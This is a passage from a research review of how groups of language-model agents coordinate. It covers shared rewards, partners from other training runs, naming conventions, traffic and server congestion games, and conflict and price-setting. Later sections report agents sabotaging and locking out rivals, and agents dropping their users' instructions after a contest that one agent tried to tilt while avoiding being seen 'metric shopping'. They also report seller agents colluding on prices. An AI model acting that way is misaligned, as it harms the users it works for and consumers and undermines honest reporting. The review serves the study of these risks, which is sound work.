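*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and individual rewards in teams of language models. Each team had four copies of one small model, all working at once with no leader or assigned roles. An agent could message one teammate or all of them, and chose when to read the messages it received. Under the shared reward, the team succeeded if at least one member got the right answer, and lost up to a quarter of its reward for using many tokens. Eight teams tried each problem separately, and training reinforced whatever the better-scoring teams had done, including their messages. Unlike a difference reward, the shared reward does not measure each member's contribution.

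In a control condition, each agent got a reward only for its own success. Training lasted 200 updates in both conditions, with the same number of attempts and the same token allowance per agent. Jha and colleagues then tested the agents on 32 new problems per task, using six random seeds.

In the first task, each agent received a private number between 1 and 99, and the team had to produce a sorted list of all four numbers. In the second, the agents searched separate copies of the same 391-room maze, and the team succeeded when any agent found the exit. A full search could take 780 moves, which was usually too many for a single agent.

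| Training | Pooling private numbers | Searching the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% | not tested |
| Shared reward, no messages | not tested | 70.3% |
| Four agents that train and work alone | not tested | 80.2% |

In the number task, an agent already knows its own number, so sending it can only help the others. Under individual reward, more and more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending at all. This is a social dilemma, because every agent would have had a better chance of succeeding if all of them had shared. Under shared reward, an agent gained whenever a teammate succeeded, and most teams settled on each member announcing its number once. Training made the agents with individual rewards stop sharing even though their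 instructions, like those of all the other agents, described the reward as shared.

In the maze, shared and individual reward did not differ significantly, but messages helped. Every agent saw the doors of a room in the same order, so agents that could not communicate tended to search the same branch first. They did much worse when the exit was behind the third door than when it was behind the first. Agents that could communicate claimed different branches and did about equally well wherever the exit was. With four agents, their lead over agents working alone was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but with six agents, their lead of 7 percentage points was significant.

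Jha and colleagues explain the maze result by noting that any agent can reach the exit alone and that its teammates' reports help it do so. This explains why agents read reports but doesn't fully explain why they send them. Only the agent that reached the exit earned the individual reward, so reporting a dead end could help a rival get there first. Claiming a branch does help the sender, because it keeps the others away.

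The agents' starting points may also matter. The maze agents first learned to imitate scripted explorers that claimed branches and reported dead ends. They already succeeded 85 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, which added only 5 or 6 points under either reward. The number teams started with no such demonstrations and a success rate below 2 per cent. Under individual reward, the maze agents therefore only had to keep a habit of sharing that the number teams had to learn from scratch.

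The number task shows more clearly that a shared reward matters when helping others brings the helper nothing. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) found a compatible result in a hunting game where one predator could catch prey alone. Predators that learned jointly from their summed reward coordinated no more than predators that learned separately from their own rewards.

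Large teams are hard to run even with a shared reward. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded with probability 0.95, an agent that needs three numbers gets them all 86 per cent of the time, but one that needs fifteen gets them all only 46 per cent of the time. In the number task, the shared-reward teams had trained with four agents and kept their advantage with up to twelve, but all the methods performed poorly with sixteen.

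The models were small, with 0.6 billion parameters for the numbers task and 1.7 billion for the maze. Each condition had only one training run. The six evaluation seeds show how much one trained model's scores vary, but not how much a second training run would differ. Two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs turned out quite differently from the rest. The agents in a team were copies of one policy, so none worked with an independently trained partner.

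### Partners from another training run

Agents that train together can develop private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". This works well within the pair but fails when one of them plays with a new partner that takes the hint as information about the color of its cards.

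Researchers therefore compare self-play scores with cross-play scores. Self-play scores come from agents that trained together, often copies of one policy, while cross-play scores come from pairing agents from separate training runs. A high cross-play score requires zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner the agent has never trained with.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show why agents trained separately can fail to coordinate. Two players each pull one lever and score nothing unless they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play training settles on one of the nine and scores 1.0, but separate training runs can settle on different levers. If each run picks among the nine at random, two agents from different runs match one time in nine,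 for an average score of 0.11. The tenth lever is the better choice with an unfamiliar partner because it is the only one with a distinct reward, so both agents can single it out without prior agreement and score 0.9.

Their method, Other-Play, finds that lever by using the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling the game that leave it unchanged. Each agent trains with its own random relabelling, so a convention such as "pull the third lever" stops working. In the lever game, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues prove that if every designer uses Other-Play, none can do better by switching to another method. The proof assumes that the game has no meaningful labels, and the designers must know the symmetries in advance.

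Relabelling does not remove every private convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and only 12.18 with a bot that imitates humans. More recent work has looked for other cues that unfamiliar partners can share. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, agents that must choose the same card use each other's attention as a signal.

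General-purpose language models have now overtaken these specialised methods on two difficult benchmarks. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave models the rules of a game and asked them to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The model could test its program only against a copy of itself, then revise it. These are the scores on one kitchen layout of Overcooked V2, a cooking game:

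| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 172 | 36 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 |

Programs written by language models had the highest cross-play scores on all six layouts and in Yokai, another cooperative game. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. Some gaps between self-play and cross-play remained. On one layout, for example, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play. In Hanabi, the programs did worse than the best older methods in both self-play and cross-play. But models that received a written description of human players' conventions wrote programs that did better than the older methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions.

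The models' shared background is a likely reason for their high cross-play scores. Hu and colleagues mention the classic puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. People can solve it because they know the same landmarks, but networks that learn a game from scratch have no such common knowledge. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so they may form similar ideas of a sensible plan. They probably did not simply remember solutions to the benchmark, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six layouts. A shared background cannot be the whole explanation, because earlier research found that programs written by models such as GPT-5.2 coordinated badly even in simple tasks. However, those models wrote each program in one go, without testing it.

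These results are evidence against Trivedi and colleagues' prediction that more capable agents will keep failing with unfamiliar partners unless training changes. But they cover only games with a shared reward, in which the partner is also trying to coordinate, and most of the scores come from pairing separate runs of the same model. Chirra and colleagues call success in such pairings necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well coordination methods still work when details of their implementation change.

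### Strangers with goals of their own

Outside these games, an unfamiliar partner may want something different. Melting Pot, a collection of test games, includes strangers who share the agents' goals and strangers who don't. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) separates the physical game from the other agents in it. Developers may train their agents in the game as they like, but the test adds a background population that those agents have never met, and the agents cannot learn during the test. The games have between two and sixteen players and range from common interest to conflict. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that a test usually mixes these strangers with familiar agents from the group under test.

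Testing agents with unfamiliar partners reveals failures that self-play scores miss. For example, Piche and colleagues' agents, trained on summed reward, were nearly perfect with each other but did badly against an unfamiliar greedy agent.

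## Experiments on agreeing and spreading out in groups of language models

Some tasks reward agents for making the same choice as others, such as using one name for a shared file, while other tasks reward them for choosing differently, such as joining the shorter queue. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They gave 301 people and 16 language models requests such as "name any city in the world". Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and the rest for differing from one. Each model's partner was a copy of itself. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

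| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Rewarded for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Rewarded for differing | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentive. When asked for any positive number, they answered "1" about 6 per cent of the time, but when they had to match a partner, they answered "1" 79 per cent of the time. They were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Differing should be the easier task, since two players who each pick one of 100 cities at random will differ 99 times out of 100.

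Larger groups show the same contrast, even though they have no leader and no reward for the group's result.

### How a group settles on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used a naming game to study how conventions form. The standard group had 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings and was told to maximise its own points. The instructions didn't mention a wider group, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but not to seek agreement across the group.

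Matches were rare at first. Agents tended to repeat a letter that had just worked and to switch after a failure, so one letter eventually became the most common. With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 and groups that could use the whole alphabet also reached agreement.

All ten letters had the same payoff, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance could predict which one would win. Yet some letters won far more often than others. When the list included A, this was because most agents chose A from the start. But a favourite also emerged when the only options were Q and M, even though agents had no clear initial preference between them. For example, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time.

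The bias came from how agents reacted to their experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had tried M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had tried Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third meeting, 56 per cent of choices were M, and each successful match on M then made the next one more likely. Testing only an agent's first choice would not have revealed this bias.

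Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, that such biases matter more in larger groups. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of 3 agents settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time. The figure was 72 per cent for groups of 10, 98 per cent for groups of 100 and practically 100 per cent for groups of 1,000. Chance early choices often decide the result in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so the bias determines the result.

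Interaction could even reverse the agents' preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A developer who tests a few agents may therefore wrongly predict what a thousand will do.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. Once everyone agreed on a letter, they added agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on whether the group had first agreed on the letter it was biased towards. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter they were less biased towards with no committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. An attacker who controlled a few agents might therefore change some conventions easily,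 but would struggle to change others.

### Following the majority

In the naming game, an agent learns only what its own partners chose. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead studied agents that can see everyone's choice (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). A group begins evenly divided between two meaningless options, such as "k" and "z". One agent at a time reads a list of the others' current choices and chooses again. The agents have no memory or score, and their instructions don't ask them to agree. The researchers randomly swapped the labels to cancel out any preference for one label.

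Nearly all the models followed the same rule. If m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, an agent chooses the first with probability

½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Physicists use the same formula for the tiny magnets inside a piece of iron, which tend to line up with one another.

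A β of 1 separates groups whose majority tends to shrink from those whose majority grows. Suppose the group is split 60:40, so m is 0.2. With β at 0.5, an agent joins the majority 55 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. With β at 3, an agent joins the majority 77 per cent of the time, so the majority grows.

Complete agreement takes a stronger force, because agents occasionally leave even a large majority. In a unanimous group, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). This gives roughly one expected dissenter at a time when β equals half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Groups soon reach unanimity above that level, but below it the expected wait for unanimity grows exponentially with group size.

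For most models, the majority force also weakened as groups grew. Groups could be expected to agree up to a size of about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still stronger than agreement required at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models generally had higher limits, and these models are now old, so current models may have higher limits still.

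De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain roughly 150 to 200 stable relationships. The comparison is weak because no people took the same test and because maintaining a friendship is much harder than copying a letter.

In the naming game, by contrast, larger groups still agreed, and their choice became more predictable. Flint and colleagues point out that their agents learn from one partner at a time, whereas De Marzo's agents read a list of the whole group.

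De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that these results did not show that agents could already work together on complex tasks. The task had no right answer, so it couldn't test whether agents would resist a majority that was wrong. AlphaGalileo's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* mentions a follow-up study in which groups of agents unanimously made wrong decisions.

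### Fifty agents and two roads

On the two roads described earlier, following the majority is a mistake. Ezaki and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning switched off, choose a road every morning for 60 simulated days. They gave each agent the rules and a record of its own last five trips, and told it to consider how other drivers might react to the day's traffic broadcast, which was the same for everyone. They ran the simulation ten times with each of four kinds of broadcast.

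| Broadcast | Average share on the busier road | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 73% | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 63% | 64 |
| The same tip with a warning | 97% | 95 |

An even split takes 60 minutes, and 50 drivers tossing coins would average 60.8 minutes, so every broadcast did worse than coin tosses.

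Without a broadcast, the agents switched roads together. In one run, a random 21:29 split between the two roads became 29:21 on the second day. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, while almost all the others stayed, producing a 2:48 split. From then on, nearly every agent changed roads every day.

The warning had the opposite effect and kept the crowd in one place. The broadcast warned that many drivers were expected to see the same tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. About 96 per cent of the agents therefore avoided that road, leaving it almost empty. The next morning's broadcast recommended the same road with the same warning, and they avoided it again. All ten groups were still repeating this pattern after 100 days.

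This state is not an equilibrium because a driver who switched alone from a 47:3 split would save 69 minutes, as calculated earlier. The agents therefore failed to act even in their own individual interest, so this was not a social dilemma.

The agents didn't correct the mistake with experience. In a version with 20 agents, those that had just had a slow trip changed roads only 3 per cent of the time, while the few that had tried the empty road and had a fast trip went back to the crowded one the next day. In one run, 89 per cent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations may not describe how the model chose, but they fit the pattern. It makes sense for an agent to stay if it expects everyone else to switch, but if all the agents expect this, they all stay and the road remains crowded.

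Trips were shorter when only some agents got the tip and warning than when all or none did. In groups of 20, the average trip took 65 minutes when 5 agents got the tip and warning and the other 15 saw the travel times. It took 71 minutes when everyone saw the travel times and 95 when everyone got the tip and warning. About 70 per cent of agents that saw the times chose the less crowded road, compared with 4 per cent of warned agents, so mixing the two brought the group closer to an even split.

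The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips, and neither got stuck in the same way. Reasoning cut GPT-5.4 mini's average trip under the warning from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even with the tip alone, averaging 92 minutes, and did not get stuck with reasoning switched off.

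### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. The groups averaged 62 minutes whether they saw the travel times or the tip with its warning, the same average a group of 20 would get by tossing coins. Groups of 20 GPT agents took 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

Some of the people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and overall they took it about half the time. These lasting differences may have kept the roads balanced, although the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

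Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | Whole group (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With 15 agents, the people took the recommended road 91 per cent of the time, while the agents almost always avoided it. If all 15 agents had used one road and all 5 people the other, the agents' trips would have taken 80 minutes and the people's 40, close to the observed averages. The people seem to have adapted by staying on fast roads and leaving slow ones, with little idea of how many players were AI. Their average estimate of the AI share rose only from 63 to 69 per cent as the true share rose from 25 to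 75 per cent.

The mixed groups did better than groups made up only of agents, but the agents bore nearly all the remaining losses. If agents behaved this way in real traffic, their users would be the ones delayed. The comparison between group types is not fully randomized, because the researchers filled the groups that needed more people first.

### A server left idle

The agents on the roads reacted to a forecast that turned out to be false. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested whether accurate information would be enough. Each of 16 agents had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B, or wait. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the shared status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down.

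Agents first had to discover that A had recovered, but with their basic instructions they almost never tried it while the report listed it as down. In one version of the test, a 69-word note explaining that A could recover cut GPT-6 Luna's share of missed deadlines from 61 to 7 per cent.

The next task was to divide jobs between two servers, A and B. The researchers fixed the earlier rounds so that nine agents remained for the last, when A could process six jobs and B two. All nine saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost all their jobs to A, so B went almost unused and only about six jobs were completed. Again, this was not an equilibrium, because if eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending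 about two thirds of its jobs to B and completing 4.9 on average.

If all the agents choose A independently with the same probability, they can complete at most 7.4 jobs on average, which happens when that probability is about 0.74. To test whether a difference between the agents would help them spread out, the researchers added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

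| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Both arrangements used the same prompts, grouped differently, and Sol chose A about equally often in each, 160 and 158 times out of 216. When agents in a group shared a common number, they tended to make the same choice, and in 7 of the 24 groups most of them chose B, which could process only two jobs. When they had different numbers, they made different choices. Sol had in effect invented a rule for using the number, since in a related test it never chose B when its number was below 0.7 but did so two thirds of the time when the number was higher.

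Haiku's agents spread out only when their instructions explained how to use the number. When the instructions told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and the rest to choose A, Haiku and Sol both followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Simply telling Haiku's agents that nine of them were competing made no difference.

Independent random numbers still leave the final split to chance. Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would complete eight jobs, the most the servers can handle. This split is an equilibrium because no agent could improve its chances by switching. An agent at A has a 6 in 7 chance of success, which would fall to 2 in 3 if it moved to B, and the agents at B are certain to succeed. A referee like the one in the game of chicken could therefore privately assign each agent to a server, and each agent would have a reason to obey.

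### Why copies struggle to divide work

Similar agents can agree easily but find it hard to divide labour. Suppose each copy of a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Tokyo" with probability 0.1. Two copies will match 82 per cent of the time. If the model always answers "Paris", they will always match. To differ more often, agents must either choose more randomly or favour different answers.

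Ballestero and colleagues tested both remedies. Raising a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, made its copies better at giving different answers and worse at giving the same one. Pairing different models also reduced agreement. When any valid answer would do, agreement fell from 58 per cent between copies to an average of 36 per cent across all pairs of models, still far above the 14 per cent for people. Using agents from several companies would therefore probably help only partly. Models also got better at giving different answers when instructed to write a long list of answers and pick one at random, so a lack of other answers was not the main problem.

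Similarity between agents can make results worse even when the agents never compete for a road or a server. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms that use AI to screen job applicants, half of whom would be highly productive. If one system reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, 73 per cent of each firm's hires are highly productive. If both read the same documents, they make the same mistakes, and the figure falls to 69 per cent.

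A shared reward doesn't remove this problem. In the maze experiment by Jha and colleagues, agents that shared a reward but could not exchange messages tended to search the same branch first. In their server study, Ezaki and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, in which agents had a common goal and a target for how many should take part. Agents that saw the same identifier all still made the same choice, but when agents had private random numbers, the group did nearly as well as it would have with independent random choices.

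Similarity doesn't always cause failure. Copies of GPT-5.4 mini stayed fairly balanced when they received the tip without the warning. On the servers, sending every job to A wasted nothing when only six jobs were left or when there was time for another round. Copies do badly when they receive the same information, respond to it in the same way and together need more of something than is available. Nobody has yet tested whether mixing models would get the groups stuck on one road to spread out.

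### How much depends on the set-up

Small changes in a prompt can greatly change the results. One rewording of the road warning cut the average trip from 95 minutes to 83, and adding yesterday's travel times to the plain tip raised the average from 64 to 80. Even with identical prompts, Luna's agents chose A between 27 and 52 per cent of the time before seeing the record of A's success, depending on the date of the test. The direction of an effect is therefore more informative than its exact size.

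The prompts may also have encouraged the behaviour the researchers observed. In the road experiment, the researchers told agents to think about other drivers' reactions, which may have led the agents to put too much weight on the warning. In the naming game, the experimenters asked the model to predict what a player would do and treated its prediction as the player's move.

These games can show that a kind of failure is possible and what makes it more or less likely, but not how often it happens among deployed agents. Deployed agents may be able to message one another, reserve a place in a queue or rely on software that divides up the jobs. They also act for people with something at stake, and an agent that readily copies a meaningless letter may not follow a convention that costs its user money.

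## Experiments with competing goals: conflict, truce and price-fixing

Agents that act for different people may have instructions that directly conflict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deliberately created such a conflict in an experiment described in its paper *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

### Three agents and one program

In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The program ran on a computer that all three could access, and at first none had any information about the others. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and each run lasted four hours.

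With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged one another's more and more aggressively. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes to one another, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

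In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid what it had done and made peace, so a truce at the end does not mean the run was peaceful. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative, and that they can take forceful action more quickly. If people had been relying on the program, a lockout might have harmed them before the truce.

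The conflict resembles a three-player game of chicken. Each agent would prefer the other two to yield, but if none yields, none gets a working program. All three therefore gain from ending the fight, even though only one language can win. The agents in each run were copies of one model, so the 98 per cent result does not show how Mythos 5 would do against an agent that keeps fighting. It might do badly, as Piche and colleagues' summed-reward agents did against a greedy partner.

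Agents can also fail to agree even when they can talk. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut their rewards. In another test, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

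### A contest that the users never agreed to

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language made the program perform best. In one such run, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". After Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and dropped their users' instructions.

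Like the referee in chicken, the contest gave the agents a way to decide who should yield. It may have picked the fastest program, but two users did not get what they had asked for, and nobody consulted them. A user might want Go because her team knows no other language, and a speed test would not measure that. When the agents instead stopped and called for a human, the decision went back to people. Anthropic classifies both outcomes as truces because the agents agreed, whether or not their users would have.

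### How rival sellers can keep prices high

When agents agree on prices, they can hurt people who have no agent in the group. Suppose two shops buy a product for 10 and can charge any whole-number price. Twelve customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and none will pay more than 20. If both shops charge 20, each earns 60 a day. A shop that cuts its price to 19 gets all twelve customers and earns 108. The shops can then keep undercutting each other until both charge 11. At that price each earns 6 a day, and neither gains by undercutting again.

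If a shop expects undercutting to start a permanent price war, undercutting gains it 48 today and costs it 54 on every later day. It does better to keep charging 20 as long as the chance of another day's trading is at least 47 per cent. With four shops, each earns only 30 at the high price, so undercutting is more tempting and the required chance rises to 74 per cent. The shops can keep the price high without ever communicating, even though each cares only about its own profit. Economists call this tacit collusion. The folk theorem allows many other stable patterns too, so it does not predict that real sellers will find this one.

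Several of the experiments below use the same standard market, in which two sellers offer slightly different products that each cost 1 to make. If each seller chooses its best price for a single round, given the other's price, both charge 1.47, which is the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92, or 31 per cent more, and customers would buy 23 per cent less.

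### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple learning programs in this market. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected long-run profit from each possible price after each combination of last round's prices. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries, and the program updated one entry per round. It chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate.

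The sellers learned to charge well above the competitive price. On a scale where competitive profit is 0 per cent and monopoly profit is 100 per cent, two sellers averaged between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the learning settings. In the main setting, the average was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

High prices could mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing chances to undercut. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in response, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that was forced to cut ended up worse off. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a cut, made little more than competitive profits. These results are good evidence that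 punishment kept prices high, because the researchers intervened instead of only observing.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the learning programs with copies of GPT-4. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise its user's long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or say that the rival was an AI. One version of the prompt stressed profit again, while the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

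Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, for 300 rounds each time. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. The prompt that stressed profit led to higher prices than the other and to near-monopoly profits. In 2026 they tried the profit prompt again with GPT-5.2.

| | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt about undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
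| GPT-5.2, prompt stressing profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The agents' notes sometimes mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Notes about price wars therefore affect prices, but effects of this size explain only part of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices. Agents also tended to follow their rival's last price up or down, which is consistent with rewarding and punishing the rival. A seller that merely copied its rival would show the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence of reward and punishment than Calvano and colleagues obtained by forcing price cuts.

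Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms decide how much to make of each of two products over 50 rounds. The more the firms made of a product, the lower its price. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only maker of one product. Neither returned to the market it had left, although that would have been profitable in the short run. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73 per cent of its competitive level.

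Lin and colleagues tested six models, pairing each with a copy of itself. Many divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. The researchers may have encouraged this by telling agents in the prompt that making none of a product could be justified if that raised profit.

Anthropic's pricing game had three to eight sellers, who all paid a wholesale price of 10. When the sellers had a private channel, they quickly colluded. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed the channel, the sellers used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it published no price or profit levels, and sellers of identical goods would also match prices in a competitive market. The evidence of collusion is clearer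 with the channel because the sellers stated their aim.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar case from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in a simulated vending business. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote, "my pricing coordination worked".

### Objections and later results

Calvano and colleagues themselves raised the problem of training time. Their programs typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer learning program that also updates its estimates for similar prices. It could settle on high prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the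 rest, a cut usually raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent. The objection about training time largely does not apply to language models, because they reach high prices within 300 rounds and need no special training.

Some high prices may also be temporary. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that Q-learning programs without memory should eventually reach the competitive equilibrium if they keep experimenting. However, this takes an enormously long time when the programs put a high value on future profit, and customers would pay the high prices in the meantime. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) points out that many studies let experimentation fade away, whereas the harm to society depends on whether collusion survives continued experimentation.

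Collusion also depends on the choice of algorithm. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Asker and colleagues traced collusion to the way Q-learning updates only the action it has just taken. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other learning algorithms in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had reached roughly competitive prices.

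Even in that market, language models kept prices high when Bichler and colleagues had them set a price every round after reading the full history of both sellers' prices. Prices fell to nearly competitive levels when the models saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 rounds. In further tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change. Each of those tests had only five runs, and the results varied widely between runs, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

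The outcome also depends on the rival. In one run, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell. The model matched the program's price from the third round on, and by round 21 both prices had risen to the highest allowed. Another model faced a fast-learning program that stayed just below the model's price and took 71 per cent of the profit. The model gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

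In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how differences between sellers affect prices, using a version of DeepSeek-R1 in the standard market. Two sellers told to value future profit charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10 per cent when one seller cared only about the current round, and to 7 per cent when one could not see its rival's past prices. Against Q-learning programs, it was between 2 and 8 per cent. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

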